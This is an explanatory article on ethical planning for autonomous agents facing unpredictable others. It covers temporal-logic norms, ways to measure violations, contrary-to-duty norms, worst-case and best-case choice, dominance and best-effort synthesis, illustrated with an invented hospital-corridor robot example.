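# Ethical planning among unpredictable agents when no safe outcome can be guaranteed

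## Why a guaranteed safe plan may not exist

Ethical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how an agent can pursue a goal while keeping ethical rules. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car. Much of the difficulty comes from other agents that it does not control, such as an oncoming driver or a visitor standing in a hospital robot's path. Often no plan keeps all the rules whatever these others do, but the agent still has to act. Researchers have proposed several standards for choosing among imperfect plans: make the worst case as mild as possible, minimise the expected violation, avoid responsibility for harm, or pick the plan one could best defend afterwards. Which standard is sensible depends partly on why no perfect plan exists, and the reasons can be quite different.

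### The vocabulary of planning

In a planning problem, a *state* describes the world at one moment (the robot is at the door, the child is by the window), and an *action* takes the world from one state to the next. A *history* is one complete sequence of states and the actions everyone took. A *plan*, often called a "policy" or "strategy", is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it may reach. The simplest kind is a fixed sequence of actions. The *horizon* is the number of steps the plan has to cover.

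A *norm*, or value, is a condition that a history ought to satisfy, such as "nobody is ever harmed". Norms apply to whole histories because a final state may not show everything that happened earlier, such as an injury that has since healed. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

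The standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice is the *Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The probabilities for each state and action add up to 1 and do not depend on earlier states or actions. Once the agent fixes a plan, the probability of any history is the product of the transition probabilities along it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) lists applications of the model from aircraft collision avoidance to disease management. The ethical planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses the same model with a finite horizon and adds a set of moral theories.

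A Markov decision process needs a probability for every transition, and these probabilities are often unknown. A weaker kind of model specifies only which outcomes are possible. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) uses models of this kind, in which the agent acts and the environment responds with one of several possible reactions, none of which has an assigned probability. This is different from treating the reactions as equally likely. For example, someone who knows only that a child may stand still, wander or run has no basis for putting the chance of running at one in three.

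Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, consider it restrictive to require precisely known probabilities. They survey models in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set, such as between 0.6 and 0.8. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the modeller's lack of knowledge. They argue that ordinary Markov decision processes handle randomness adequately but not ignorance.

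### The corridor case

In an invented example, a robot is carrying urgent medicine along a hospital corridor where a child is playing. Two norms require that the child is never harmed and that the medicine arrives without delay. At the entrance, the robot can drive through at full speed (Fast), creep past (Slow), or hold back until the corridor is clear (Wait). It must commit to one of these plans before it finds out whether the child will stay put, wander across or run at it. We assume for now that the robot's choice doesn't affect what the child does.

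A *violation cost* is a number that measures how badly a history breaks the norms, where zero means no violation. Each entry below lists the violation cost for harm, then the one for delay. All the numbers, including the probabilities, are made up.

| Plan | Child stays put (0.7) | Child wanders across (0.2) | Child runs at the robot (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 4 + 0 | 20 + 0 |
| Slow | 0 + 2 | 0 + 2 | 6 + 2 |
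| Wait | 0 + 6 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 6 |

This is about as small as a Markov decision process can be, with one decision and a horizon of one step. Without the probabilities in the top row, the problem specifies only which outcomes are possible. Adding harm to delay requires the substantial assumption that both can be measured on one scale, so the table lists them separately for readers who reject it.

Fast violates nothing if the child stays put, but every other entry in the table involves a violation. When the child wanders across, Fast does some harm and the other two plans deliver late. When the child runs, Fast does serious harm, Slow does some harm and delivers late, and Wait delivers late. The child wanders or runs three times in ten, and in those cases even a robot that could foresee the child's movements perfectly would have no plan without a violation, because it cannot control what the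 child does. Foresight would still help it choose the least bad plan, which is Fast if the child stays put, Slow if the child wanders and Wait if the child runs.

### What a guarantee requires

A *guarantee*, or winning strategy, is a plan that keeps every norm whatever the other agents do and however chance events turn out. Let π be the agent's plan, let ε be a strategy for the environment (everything the agent does not control), and let Play(π, ε) be the single history they produce together. Let φ stand for all the norms. De Giacomo and colleagues call π *winning* if Play(π, ε) ends and satisfies φ for every ε, and *cooperative* if this happens for at least one ε. In the corridor, Fast is cooperative, but no plan is winning.

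The requirement is strict because a single plan has to work for every ε. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues present the search for such a plan as a two-player game in which the environment is an adversary trying to make the norms fail. Their example is a self-driving car that wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The oncoming car can drive into the square where the two paths cross and stay there forever, so no plan guarantees that the self-driving car will complete its turn without a collision. If the designers assume that the oncoming car always moves on eventually, a guaranteed plan exists, because the self-driving car can wait until the other car has passed.

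Many guarantees rest on assumptions like this. If we assume that the child stays put, Fast is guaranteed to be safe. The proof would be valid, but its assumption would be false three times in ten. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note more generally that a provable guarantee applies to the model, not to the actual system.

### Conflicting norms, other agents and chance

One reason a guaranteed safe plan may not exist is that the agent's values cannot all be satisfied together. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues define a *moral problem* as a triple (Ω, γ, s₀), where Ω is a set of values, γ describes what each action does, and s₀ is the starting state. Let Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) be the set of values in Ω that hold in the history generated by plan π. The problem is a *moral conflict* if no plan of any length satisfies every value, meaning that for every length k, there is no plan π of length k with Sat(Ω,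 π, s₀, γ) = Ω. The definition is deliberately broad, so it also covers clashes that involve practical values such as "do not leave doors open".

Grandi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which delays the blood, or sound an air-horn, which is annoying anywhere and dangerous near the operating theatre. Its values and goals include arriving without delay and never annoying anyone, and no sequence of actions achieves both. This conflict arises even though everything in the example is predictable. The model has a single agent and actions with fixed effects, so the person always moves when asked.

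This conflict depends on the starting state, since it would not arise if the corridor were empty. The same paper defines two other kinds: a physical conflict, which arises from every starting state given how actions work, and a logical conflict, which arises however actions work. For example, there is a logical conflict if one norm requires a door to be always open and another requires it to be always shut.

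Official rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite advice in one Singapore driving handbook to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and a ban in another on crossing a solid double white line. To get past a badly parked car on a narrow road, a self-driving car may have to break one of these rules. It could obey both by waiting behind the parked car indefinitely, so the conflict arises only because it is also supposed to reach its destination. Similarly, in the corridor, Wait never harms the child, so the robot would have a guarantee if lateness did not count as a violation.

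Other agents can spoil a plan even when the norms are compatible. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) describes a childcare robot that shares out toys between two children. The values are that each child ends up with a toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children end up with equal numbers. With only one toy, there is a moral conflict. With two toys, both held by the robot at the start, every value is satisfied by a *joint plan* in which the robot gives one toy to each child and the children do nothing. But the robot controls only its own actions. One child can block every handover by grabbing at the same toy, because a contested toy stays where it is in the model, while the other child moves toys around to break as many values as possible. The robot therefore has no guaranteed safe plan, even though the two-toy case contains no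 moral conflict. Real children are unlikely to behave this way, but a guarantee must, by definition, hold even if they do.

A robot can break a norm by chance even when nobody else is present, for example when a wheel slips or a noisy sensor misses an obstacle. Engineers tend to handle this by limiting the risk. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe specifications that keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a threshold λ and cap the expected cost of reaching the goal. Setting λ to zero requires a guarantee, which often no plan can provide. The probabilities in the corridor table also treat the child as a source of chance. This is convenient, but a child may react to what the robot does.

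The reasons can also combine. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2021) imagine four pedestrians stranded on a highway in front of two self-driving cars that are too close to stop. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus. All nine combinations kill somebody, so the cars could not save everyone even if they planned together. Acting alone, the first car has even less control. If it pulls right, it will certainly kill its own passengers and some people on the bus. If it doesn't, the pedestrians die, the two cars collide, or the second car hits a bus, depending partly on what the second car does.

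### Stopping is also a choice

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin observe in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021) that when no plan can guarantee success, the usual algorithms declare the task unrealisable and return no plan. This is useful at the design stage, because it shows engineers that their requirements are too strong. But a robot already at the corridor entrance will stay there if it has no plan, just as it would under Wait, and the medicine will be late, at a cost of 6 in every column. Waiting may well be the right thing to do, but justifying it requires comparing that 6 with the risks of the other plans, and the usual algorithms don't make that comparison.

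Naumov and Yew reach a related conclusion formally. They show that giving an agent an action that ends the game does not free it from a dilemma. This is partly a product of their definitions, since an action with no next state trivially meets any condition on next states, and so the option to end the game can never rule out a dilemma. The practical argument, that switching off the robot leaves the patient still waiting, seems to me stronger than the formal one.

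Giving up on a goal early can also cost the agent a later chance to achieve it. De Giacomo and colleagues use the example of a robot that can be sure of cleaning a room but cannot yet be sure of delivering a package as well. A favourable response from the environment may allow it to do both, but a planner that had dropped the delivery at the outset would miss the opportunity. Aminof and colleagues prove that there is always a plan that does not needlessly prevent success. They also prove that finding one has the same worst-case complexity as looking for a guarantee, so giving up has no computational advantage by that measure.

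### The difficulty of detecting a conflict

Grandi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a moral problem is a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, even with one agent and no uncertainty. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in all cases. They prove this by joining all the values into a single goal with "and". A conflict then exists exactly when no plan reaches that goal, and checking this is a classical planning problem already known to be PSPACE-complete. Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, because each plan generates just one history to check.

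That easy case disappears when other agents act, because a single plan then belongs to many possible histories. Grandi and colleagues show that, in the toy-sharing framework, comparing two plans by their best or worst outcomes is PSPACE-complete. Looking for a guarantee against every strategy of the environment is even harder. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the norms.

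These are worst-case results, and De Giacomo and colleagues report that the blowup is rare in practice. A problem's structure can also make it much easier to solve. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driving problem on a road network of 282 cells with around 10⁸⁷ states. Under mild assumptions about the traffic, it splits into short-horizon problems of at most 4,608 states, and a laptop solved each in about 1.5 seconds. Still, a robot may not learn in time that it faces a conflict, and while it stands at the entrance computing, it is in effect carrying out Wait.

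Even a quick, correct answer about whether the norms hold would not give the robot enough information. Fast is the only plan in the corridor that could keep both norms, so a planner that checked only whether the norms hold would choose it, even though it can also incur a penalty of 20. Such a planner cannot distinguish a short delay from a collision with a child.

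## What counts as a violation and how it is measured

To choose among imperfect plans, a planner needs norms precise enough to check against a history, and a number for how badly each history violates them. Designers can calculate that number in several ways, and the method they choose can change which plan ranks best.

### Writing norms in temporal logic

Temporal logic starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is touching the child". The operator G ("always") requires a statement to hold at every step of a history, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at some step. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to hold at some step and φ to hold at every step before it. With ¬ for "not", the two corridor norms become G ¬harm and (¬deadline) U delivered. The second formula requires the medicine to arrive and the deadline not to pass before it does.

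Wongpiromsarn and colleagues distinguish safety norms, which require that bad things never happen, from liveness norms, which require that good things eventually do. One harmful step violates the safety norm G ¬harm ("harm never occurs"), whatever happens later. No one can be sure that a plain "eventually" norm has failed while the history can still continue, because the event might still happen. Designers therefore add a deadline or use finite histories, where the norm fails if the history ends before the event happens.

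Many norms apply only in certain circumstances. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, specify what would violate each of these norms, using ∧ for "and" and U for "until". Suppose an agent must do α whenever β holds. It violates this duty if F(β ∧ ¬α) is true, meaning that at some step β holds and α does not. A *maintenance* duty requires α to hold from a trigger β until a deadline δ, such as staying below walking pace from entering the corridor until leaving it. The agent violates it if F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) is true, meaning that α fails after the trigger and before δ arrives. An *achievement* duty, such as delivering the medicine in time, requires α at least once before δ. The agent violates it if F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) is true, meaning that δ arrives after the trigger without α having held.

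There is a practical reason to describe violations rather than compliance. These researchers use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent rewarded for complying with a norm also earns that reward while the norm does not apply. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) explain in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that the agent may then prolong its task to collect more reward. Penalties for violations do not create this incentive.

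### Measuring a single history

Suppose a robot must always keep at least one metre from a child and must deliver medicine on time. On one run, its distances from the child over five one-second steps are 2.0, 0.8, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.9 metres, and it delivers on time. The simplest measure sets V(h) = 0 if a run's history h satisfies every norm and V(h) = 1 otherwise. This run scores 1 because the robot came closer than one metre, and a run with a collision would also score 1.

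A finer measure counts the broken norms. Let bᵢ(h) be 1 if history h breaks norm i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the norm's weight. The violation cost is Σ wᵢbᵢ(h). With both weights set to 1, the run scores 1 out of a possible 2. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), each norm the robot keeps earns a reward, and the planner maximises the total. Because the sum of all available rewards is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the weighted count of broken norms. Neither version measures how long or how badly the robot breaks a norm.

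Counting the steps in breach takes account of how long the agent spends violating the norm. The robot is too close at three of the five steps, so it scores 3. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use a discounted version, Σ γᵗb(t), where b(t) is 1 if the agent breaks the norm at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and steps numbered from 0, the run scores 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.37. To detect repeated breaches, they track each norm with an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads the history, and reset it after every violation.

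Discounting is common in reinforcement learning, but it can oddly favour more breaches if they happen later. At γ = 0.9, one breach now counts as 1, while two breaches at steps 8 and 9 together count as only 0.82. A planner that minimises the discounted count would therefore break the norm twice later rather than once now.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, measure how much of a history one would have to delete before the rest complied. They call this the *level of unsafety*:

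λ(h, φ) = min Σ dᵢ · ϖ(φ), summing over the deleted steps i

Here dᵢ is the duration of step i, ϖ(φ) is the priority of rule φ, and the minimum is over all sets of steps whose deletion leaves a history that satisfies φ. In the example, deleting the three close steps removes three seconds, so a rule with priority 5 gives a level of 15. To compute the level, the planner adds transitions to the rule's automaton that let it continue past a breach, each with a penalty set by the priority, and finds the path with the lowest total penalty.

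For a rule about every single step, the level of unsafety is the weighted time in breach. For a rule such as "never change lanes", a history with more violations can have a lower level. A car that swerves into the left lane for one second and returns has changed lanes twice, but deleting that one second makes the history comply. A car that changes lanes once, halfway through a twenty-second drive, needs ten seconds deleted. Deletion also cannot supply a missing event. If the medicine never arrives, the only remedy is to delete the whole history, since an empty history complies by convention. The measure therefore suits safety rules better than delivery targets. Reyes Castro and colleagues use it that way, minimising unsafety only among routes that reach the planner's goal.

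*Signal temporal logic* uses measured quantities instead of true-or-false statements, so it can also express how far a norm is breached. Let p(k) be the margin at step k, here the distance minus one metre. The *robustness* η of an "always" norm is the smallest margin over the history, and that of an "eventually" norm is the largest. Two norms joined by "and" have the smaller of their two robustness values, and "not" reverses the sign. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) defines the violation cost as −min(0, η), which is zero unless η is negative. The example's margins are 1.0, −0.2, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.1 metres, so η is −0.5 and the violation cost is 0.5.

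A robot that followed the child at half a metre for all five steps would also score 0.5, because only the worst moment counts. Halder and colleagues show the same problem with a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle. A route that returns to its lane and one that stays out get equal scores if both stray equally far. To fix this, they propose combining the depth of a breach with its remaining duration, using a weight to set the trade-off. They are wary of averaging over norms. If a car violates one norm by 100 and satisfies another by 0.1, the average is about −50, which understates the violation by half.

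A margin in metres or seconds still does not express how much a breach matters, so designers have to add that judgement as a *severity weight*. Halder and colleagues sort violations into grades using thresholds α₁ < α₂ < …, so a cost between αₖ₋₁ and αₖ gets grade k. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically equivalent, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. With thresholds at 0.1 and 0.3 metres, the robot's half-metre breach gets grade 3. The harm costs of 4, 6 and 20 in the corridor table are also severity weights, set directly for each outcome. The ratios between these costs matter, but their unit is arbitrary, since doubling every cost leaves the order of the plans unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) proves a version of this for a single fixed penalty, showing that its size does not affect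 which plans minimise violations.

### Three objectives in the corridor case

"Minimise violations" is ambiguous when the outcome is uncertain, even if the penalties are fixed. The table below uses the corridor probabilities and keeps the assumption that harm and delay can be added on one scale.

| Plan | Probability of any violation | Average number of norms broken | Average cost | Highest possible cost |
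|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Slow | 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Fast is the plan least likely to involve any violation, Slow has the lowest average cost, and Wait has the mildest worst case. Slow breaks the most norms on average because it always delivers late and sometimes also harms the child, but its average cost is the lowest because most of its violations are short delays.

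A hospital that compared robots by their share of violation-free runs would choose Fast, which hits the child hard in one run out of ten. Average severity accounts for these collisions, but it depends heavily on the severity weights. If the worst collision had a weight of 17 instead of 20, Fast's average would fall to 2.5, and Fast would rank ahead of Slow.

### Norms on acts and norms on outcomes

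The rule "Never harm the child" can restrict what the robot does, so that it must never drive into the child. It can also restrict the outcome, so that the child must not come to harm from any cause. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives the example "See to it that the child stays dry." Not splashing the child is not enough, and the agent may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

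An agent can be sure of keeping every act norm if, in every state, it has some way of abstaining that no norm prohibits. The plan "always abstain" then complies whatever anyone else does, because compliance depends only on the agent's own actions. In the corridor, for example, Wait keeps the norm "never drive into the child". This guarantee does not extend to outcome norms, because other agents and chance also affect outcomes. Wait breaks the delivery norm in every column.

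An agent cannot always avoid a violation by abstaining. Hatschka and colleagues tested their norms on Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player can eat ghosts while they are scared, and prohibited Pac-Man from eating them. Pac-Man can break this norm even by standing still, because a scared ghost can move into him, and the game counts this as eating it. If he is cornered between two scared ghosts, he may have no compliant move. Over 1,000 games, the player still ate an average of about 0.03 ghosts per game. The self-driving cars in Naumov and Yew's highway dilemma have a similar problem because they are too close to stop. Abstaining also breaks a norm when the agent has a duty to act, such as answering an alarm.

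Doing nothing can let someone come to harm even when the norm permits it. Suppose the child is running towards an open stairwell and the robot could block the way. If the robot stays still and the child falls, it violates a norm that covers outcomes but not one that covers only the robot's own acts. The norm on acts keeps its guarantee only because it does not count the fall.

Act norms still have advantages. A robot can always tell whether it is complying with them, and they give it no mandate for drastic interventions such as locking the child in a room for safety. But they poorly describe what matters to the child, who is equally hurt whether the robot causes the injury or fails to prevent it. Adding a duty to help when the robot can would cover the stairwell case. But norms could then conflict again, because the robot might only be able to block the stairs by driving into the child.

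### One's own violations and everyone's

A planner can count either its own violations or those of every agent. If vᵢ(h) is the number of violations that agent i commits in history h, the first objective is to minimise v_self(h) and the second is to minimise the sum of vᵢ(h) over all agents. These objectives conflict when an agent can prevent two violations by others by committing one itself. Suppose that robots must never speed near children, and two robots are about to speed past a child. Our robot can stop them only by speeding ahead to close a door. Speeding would raise its own count from zero to one but lower the total from two to one.

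The argument for counting everyone's violations is that speeding is wrong because it endangers the child. Two dangers are then worse than one, and the child has no reason to care which robot causes them. A robot that refuses to speed, even to prevent more speeding by others, seems to protect its own record while leaving the child in more danger. Philosophers call this problem the *paradox of deontology*. If violations are so bad, it is hard to see why an agent should not commit one to prevent more of them.

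The opposing argument is stronger when the breach falls on a new victim. Suppose the robot can save two patients from being shoved only by shoving a third, who would otherwise be safe. The third patient can object that the robot is using her for other people's benefit. A norm that permits one shove whenever it prevents two does not protect her from this. Critics reply that the other two also need protection, which they do not get if the robot holds back. Defenders answer that the norm limits how one may treat a person and does not set a number of violations to minimize. This explains why preventing more shoves does not automatically justify committing one, but it does not show that the limit holds however many others are at risk. Many defenders accept exceptions in extreme cases.

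Restraint therefore seems easier to defend for the shove than for the speeding, where the same child bears all the danger. Uncertainty also narrows the gap between the two objectives, because the robot's own violation is certain while those it is meant to prevent are only predicted. If each of the two other robots has only a 0.4 chance of speeding, holding back leads to an average of 0.8 violations, compared with one if our robot speeds, so restraint is better even when judged by total violations.

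### Contrary-to-duty norms

A *contrary-to-duty norm* specifies what an agent must do once it has broken another norm. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and must order more medicine if it is not. A well-behaved agent might never reach a state where such a norm applies, so the researchers tested a similar norm by forcing their agent into the violating state and checking what it was obligated to do from there.

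The duty to repair a violation can also fall on someone other than the violator. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds contrary-to-duty norms involving several parties in the Act. For example, if a body that certifies AI systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the authority overseeing it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

Such norms cause trouble for deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The best-known puzzle comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four statements seem consistent and independent of one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that many standard systems nevertheless either derive a contradiction from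 such sets or make one statement follow from another.

Treating a contrary-to-duty norm as an exception loses part of its meaning. Hatschka and colleagues discuss rules under which a cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have one. A fence by the sea breaks no rule. A white fence inland is better than a black one, but it is still a violation. If the measure assigned it no penalty, an owner would have no reason to prefer having no fence.

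Temporal logic can also misclassify violations. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, imagines a privacy act that bans collecting personal data without a court order, but accepts destroying the data unread as compensation. The act also bans collecting medical data unless the collector may collect personal data. A firm with no court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal data. About a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical data was illegal, yet a natural translation into temporal logic classifies the firm as compliant. In that translation, the medical ban applies only if the firm never collects personal data, so collecting personal data illegally lifts the medical ban. Governatori notes that this discredits one translation, not temporal logic as a whole. A violation condition such as "the firm collects medical data with no court order"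 would catch the breach, but somebody has to do the legal reasoning before writing it.

Simple penalties can misrepresent contrary-to-duty norms in another way. Neufeld considers an agent that can do only one of a, b or c. It ought to do a, and if it does not, it ought to do b. Both b and c violate the duty to do a, so a fixed penalty punishes them equally. Suppose a robot ought to go round a child (a) or, failing that, stop and call a nurse (b). The penalty for calling the nurse would be the same as for driving on (c), so a robot designed to save time would drive on.

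Giving each norm its own penalty solves this problem. If each broken norm adds a penalty of 1, calling the nurse has a total penalty of 1 and driving on has a total of 2. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested separate penalties in Pac-Man, with one norm against eating ghosts, a conflicting norm that required eating one early in the game, and a duty to give up a turn after eating any. The agent trained with their better-performing method ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to give up a required turn about 0.003 times per game. Without any norms, the same method ate about 3.6 ghosts per game and failed to give up a turn about 3.4 times.

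The size of a trained penalty is a poor measure of how serious a violation is. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan trained a simulated merchant to avoid dangerous areas and to surrender its goods if bandits attacked it in one. When they forced the merchant through one dangerous area, it surrendered its goods and then avoided the next. The smallest penalties that produced this behaviour were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to surrender the goods. These penalties reflect how much the merchant could earn by breaking each norm, so they don't show that refusing is 23 times worse than entering.

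## Choosing when nothing is known about what others will do

Suppose the robot at the corridor entrance has no estimate of how likely the child is to stay put, wander or run. It still has the rest of the corridor table, which gives the harm and delay each plan would cause in each case. The table below adds harm to delay, as before, and shows each plan's lowest and highest total.

| Plan | Child stays put | Child wanders across | Child runs at the robot | Best case | Worst case |
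|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Slow | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

### Best case, worst case and dominance

Let C(π, ε) be the violation cost of the history that results when the agent follows plan π and the environment follows strategy ε. Under *best-case* (or optimistic) *choice*, the agent picks the plan with the lowest minimum of C(π, ε) over all ε. Under *worst-case* (or pessimistic) *choice*, it picks the plan with the lowest maximum. In the corridor, best-case choice leads to Fast, whose violation cost may be zero, and worst-case choice leads to Wait, whose violation cost never exceeds 6.

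Both methods need only the order of the costs, not their sizes. When the robot knew the probabilities, lowering the weight of the worst collision from 20 to 17 was enough to give Fast the lowest average cost. Here, both choices stay the same for any weight above 6. So a designer can use these methods if they are sure that hitting the child is worse than delivering late, even if they don't know how many times worse. But each method uses only one entry per plan. Best-case choice would lead to Fast even if the worst collision cost 2,000, and worst-case choice would lead to Wait even if only one child in a million ever ran at a robot.

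Plan π′ *dominates* plan π if C(π′, ε) ≤ C(π, ε) for every ε and C(π′, ε) < C(π, ε) for at least one. A plan is *non-dominated* if no available plan dominates it. Each of the three corridor plans has the lowest cost in one column, so all three are non-dominated. Suppose there is a fourth plan with costs 3, 3 and 8. Slow has costs 2, 2 and 8, which are lower in two columns and equal in the third, so the robot can discard the fourth plan without knowing any probabilities. Rejecting dominated plans is safe, but it doesn't help the robot choose among the other three.

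Even this rejection assumes that the child's behaviour doesn't depend on the robot's plan. If the child might run at the robot when it creeps but stand still when it follows the fourth plan, Slow would cost 8 and the fourth plan only 3. When the robot can't rule out such reactions, one plan dominates another only if its highest possible cost is no more than the other's lowest, and the two plans don't always cost the same. Wait would still dominate a plan that costs 7, 7 and 9, but nothing would dominate the plan that costs 3, 3 and 8.

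### When every plan ties

Choosing by best case or worst case sometimes fails to distinguish plans that clearly differ. Grandi and colleagues show this with their toy-sharing robot. The robot's first priority is a toy for each child, its second is the ban on taking toys, and its last is equal numbers of toys. It compares two histories by how many of the top-priority values each satisfies, and moves to the next level only if they tie.

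Suppose the robot starts with all the toys. It could hand them out peacefully, or it could hand some out and then take one back from a child. Whichever it does, the children can bring about the worst history in the model, in which neither child ends up with a toy and somebody has broken the rule against taking. Since the two plans have the same worst case, choosing by the worst case gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing by the best case favors handing the toys out peacefully, because that may satisfy every value, while taking a toy from a child breaks one even if both children cooperate. If the robot and both children chose by the best case, nobody would take anyone else's toy.

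Grandi and colleagues generalise the example. A domain is *fragile* if, for every plan an agent could follow, the others can act so that the result is as bad as any history in the model. They prove that worst-case choice always gives a tie between any two plans in a fragile domain, because all plans have equally bad worst cases.

Conversely, in a *resilient* domain, whatever plan an agent follows, the others can act so that the result is as good as any history in the model. Every plan then has an equally good best case, so best-case choice cannot distinguish between plans. The paper's example is a group of agents who want somebody to empty a bin. An agent that does nothing still gets the best result if another agent empties it, so doing nothing ties with emptying the bin.

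The bin example damages the case for best-case choice, which ranks emptying the bin no higher than doing nothing. Dominance sensibly favors emptying the bin, because that achieves the goal whatever the others do, while doing nothing achieves it only if somebody else acts. Grandi and colleagues break the tie differently, by considering which plan could leave the agent to blame.

Fragility can also come from including far-fetched possibilities in the model. The corridor is not fragile, because the cost of Wait never exceeds 6. Suppose a modeller adds a column in which a visitor shoves the robot into the child, at a total cost of 20 whichever plan the robot chose. Every plan now has a worst case of 20, so worst-case choice no longer favours plans that are safer for the child, however unlikely the shove is. Dominance is unaffected, because a column of equal entries cannot change any comparison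 between plans.

### Best-effort plans

*Best-effort synthesis*, which Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin introduced in 2021, applies dominance to a goal that each history either satisfies or fails. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) adapts it to models in which the agent acts and the environment reacts. Plan π₁ dominates plan π₂ for a goal φ if π₁ achieves φ against every environment strategy for which π₂ does. The dominance is strict if π₁ also achieves φ against at least one strategy for which π₂ does not. A plan is *best-effort* if no other plan strictly dominates it. This is the non-dominated choice described above, with a cost of 0 for success and 1 for failure.

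If a winning plan exists, the best-effort plans are exactly the winning ones. A winning plan succeeds against every environment strategy, so it strictly dominates any plan that fails against even one. An agent that looks for a best-effort plan will therefore find a winning plan whenever one exists.

A best-effort plan exists even when no plan guarantees success. The proof grades a plan at each point it can reach. The plan is *winning* at that point if it succeeds from there whatever the environment does, *pending* if it succeeds against some environment strategies but not others, and *losing* if it always fails. A plan is best-effort exactly when it has the highest grade available at every point it can reach. We can construct one by starting with any plan, finding a point where its grade is lower than it could be, and replacing everything it does from there on with a plan that has the highest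 grade available at that point. Repeating this repair produces, in the limit, a best-effort plan, whether or not the highest available grades are "winning".

The algorithm solves two games on the same graph of states, one with the environment as an adversary and the other with it as a helper. The agent follows the solution to the adversarial game wherever it can force success. If success is possible but cannot be forced, the agent follows the solution to the cooperative game. If success is impossible, it takes any permitted action. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the goal, as is the search for a guarantee. It is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain, so the running time can grow exponentially as the domain grows. For goals that only require reaching a state with some property, the running time is polynomial in the size of the goal.

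The extra work is modest in practice. The researchers tested their tool on tasks where a robot arm arranges blocks and a person may move them, so no plan is guaranteed to succeed. Finding a best-effort plan took 10–15% longer than finding a plan that merely could succeed. A solver that looked only for a guarantee finished 20–25% sooner but produced no plan. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three implementations for a more general kind of environment. The fastest found best-effort plans more quickly than leading tools found guarantees.

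One of the block tasks is to build an arch while a person can keep taking it apart. In a sample run, the robot places two blocks and the person adds a third. The robot then does nothing for a turn, and the person removes one of the robot's blocks. The robot puts the block back, the person helps again, and the robot completes the arch. The robot's idle turn still counts as best effort because the arch remained possible. The definition does not factor in wasted time or how bad a failure is.

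This omission is serious in the corridor. If the goal is to keep both norms, only Fast can achieve it. Fast therefore strictly dominates Slow and Wait and is the only best-effort plan, even though it risks the worst collision. Best-effort synthesis works well for planners that would otherwise give up on a difficult task. But when norms conflict, combining them into one goal can lead an agent to try to keep them all and risk breaking the most important one, which it could have been sure of keeping.

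### Adding priorities and costs

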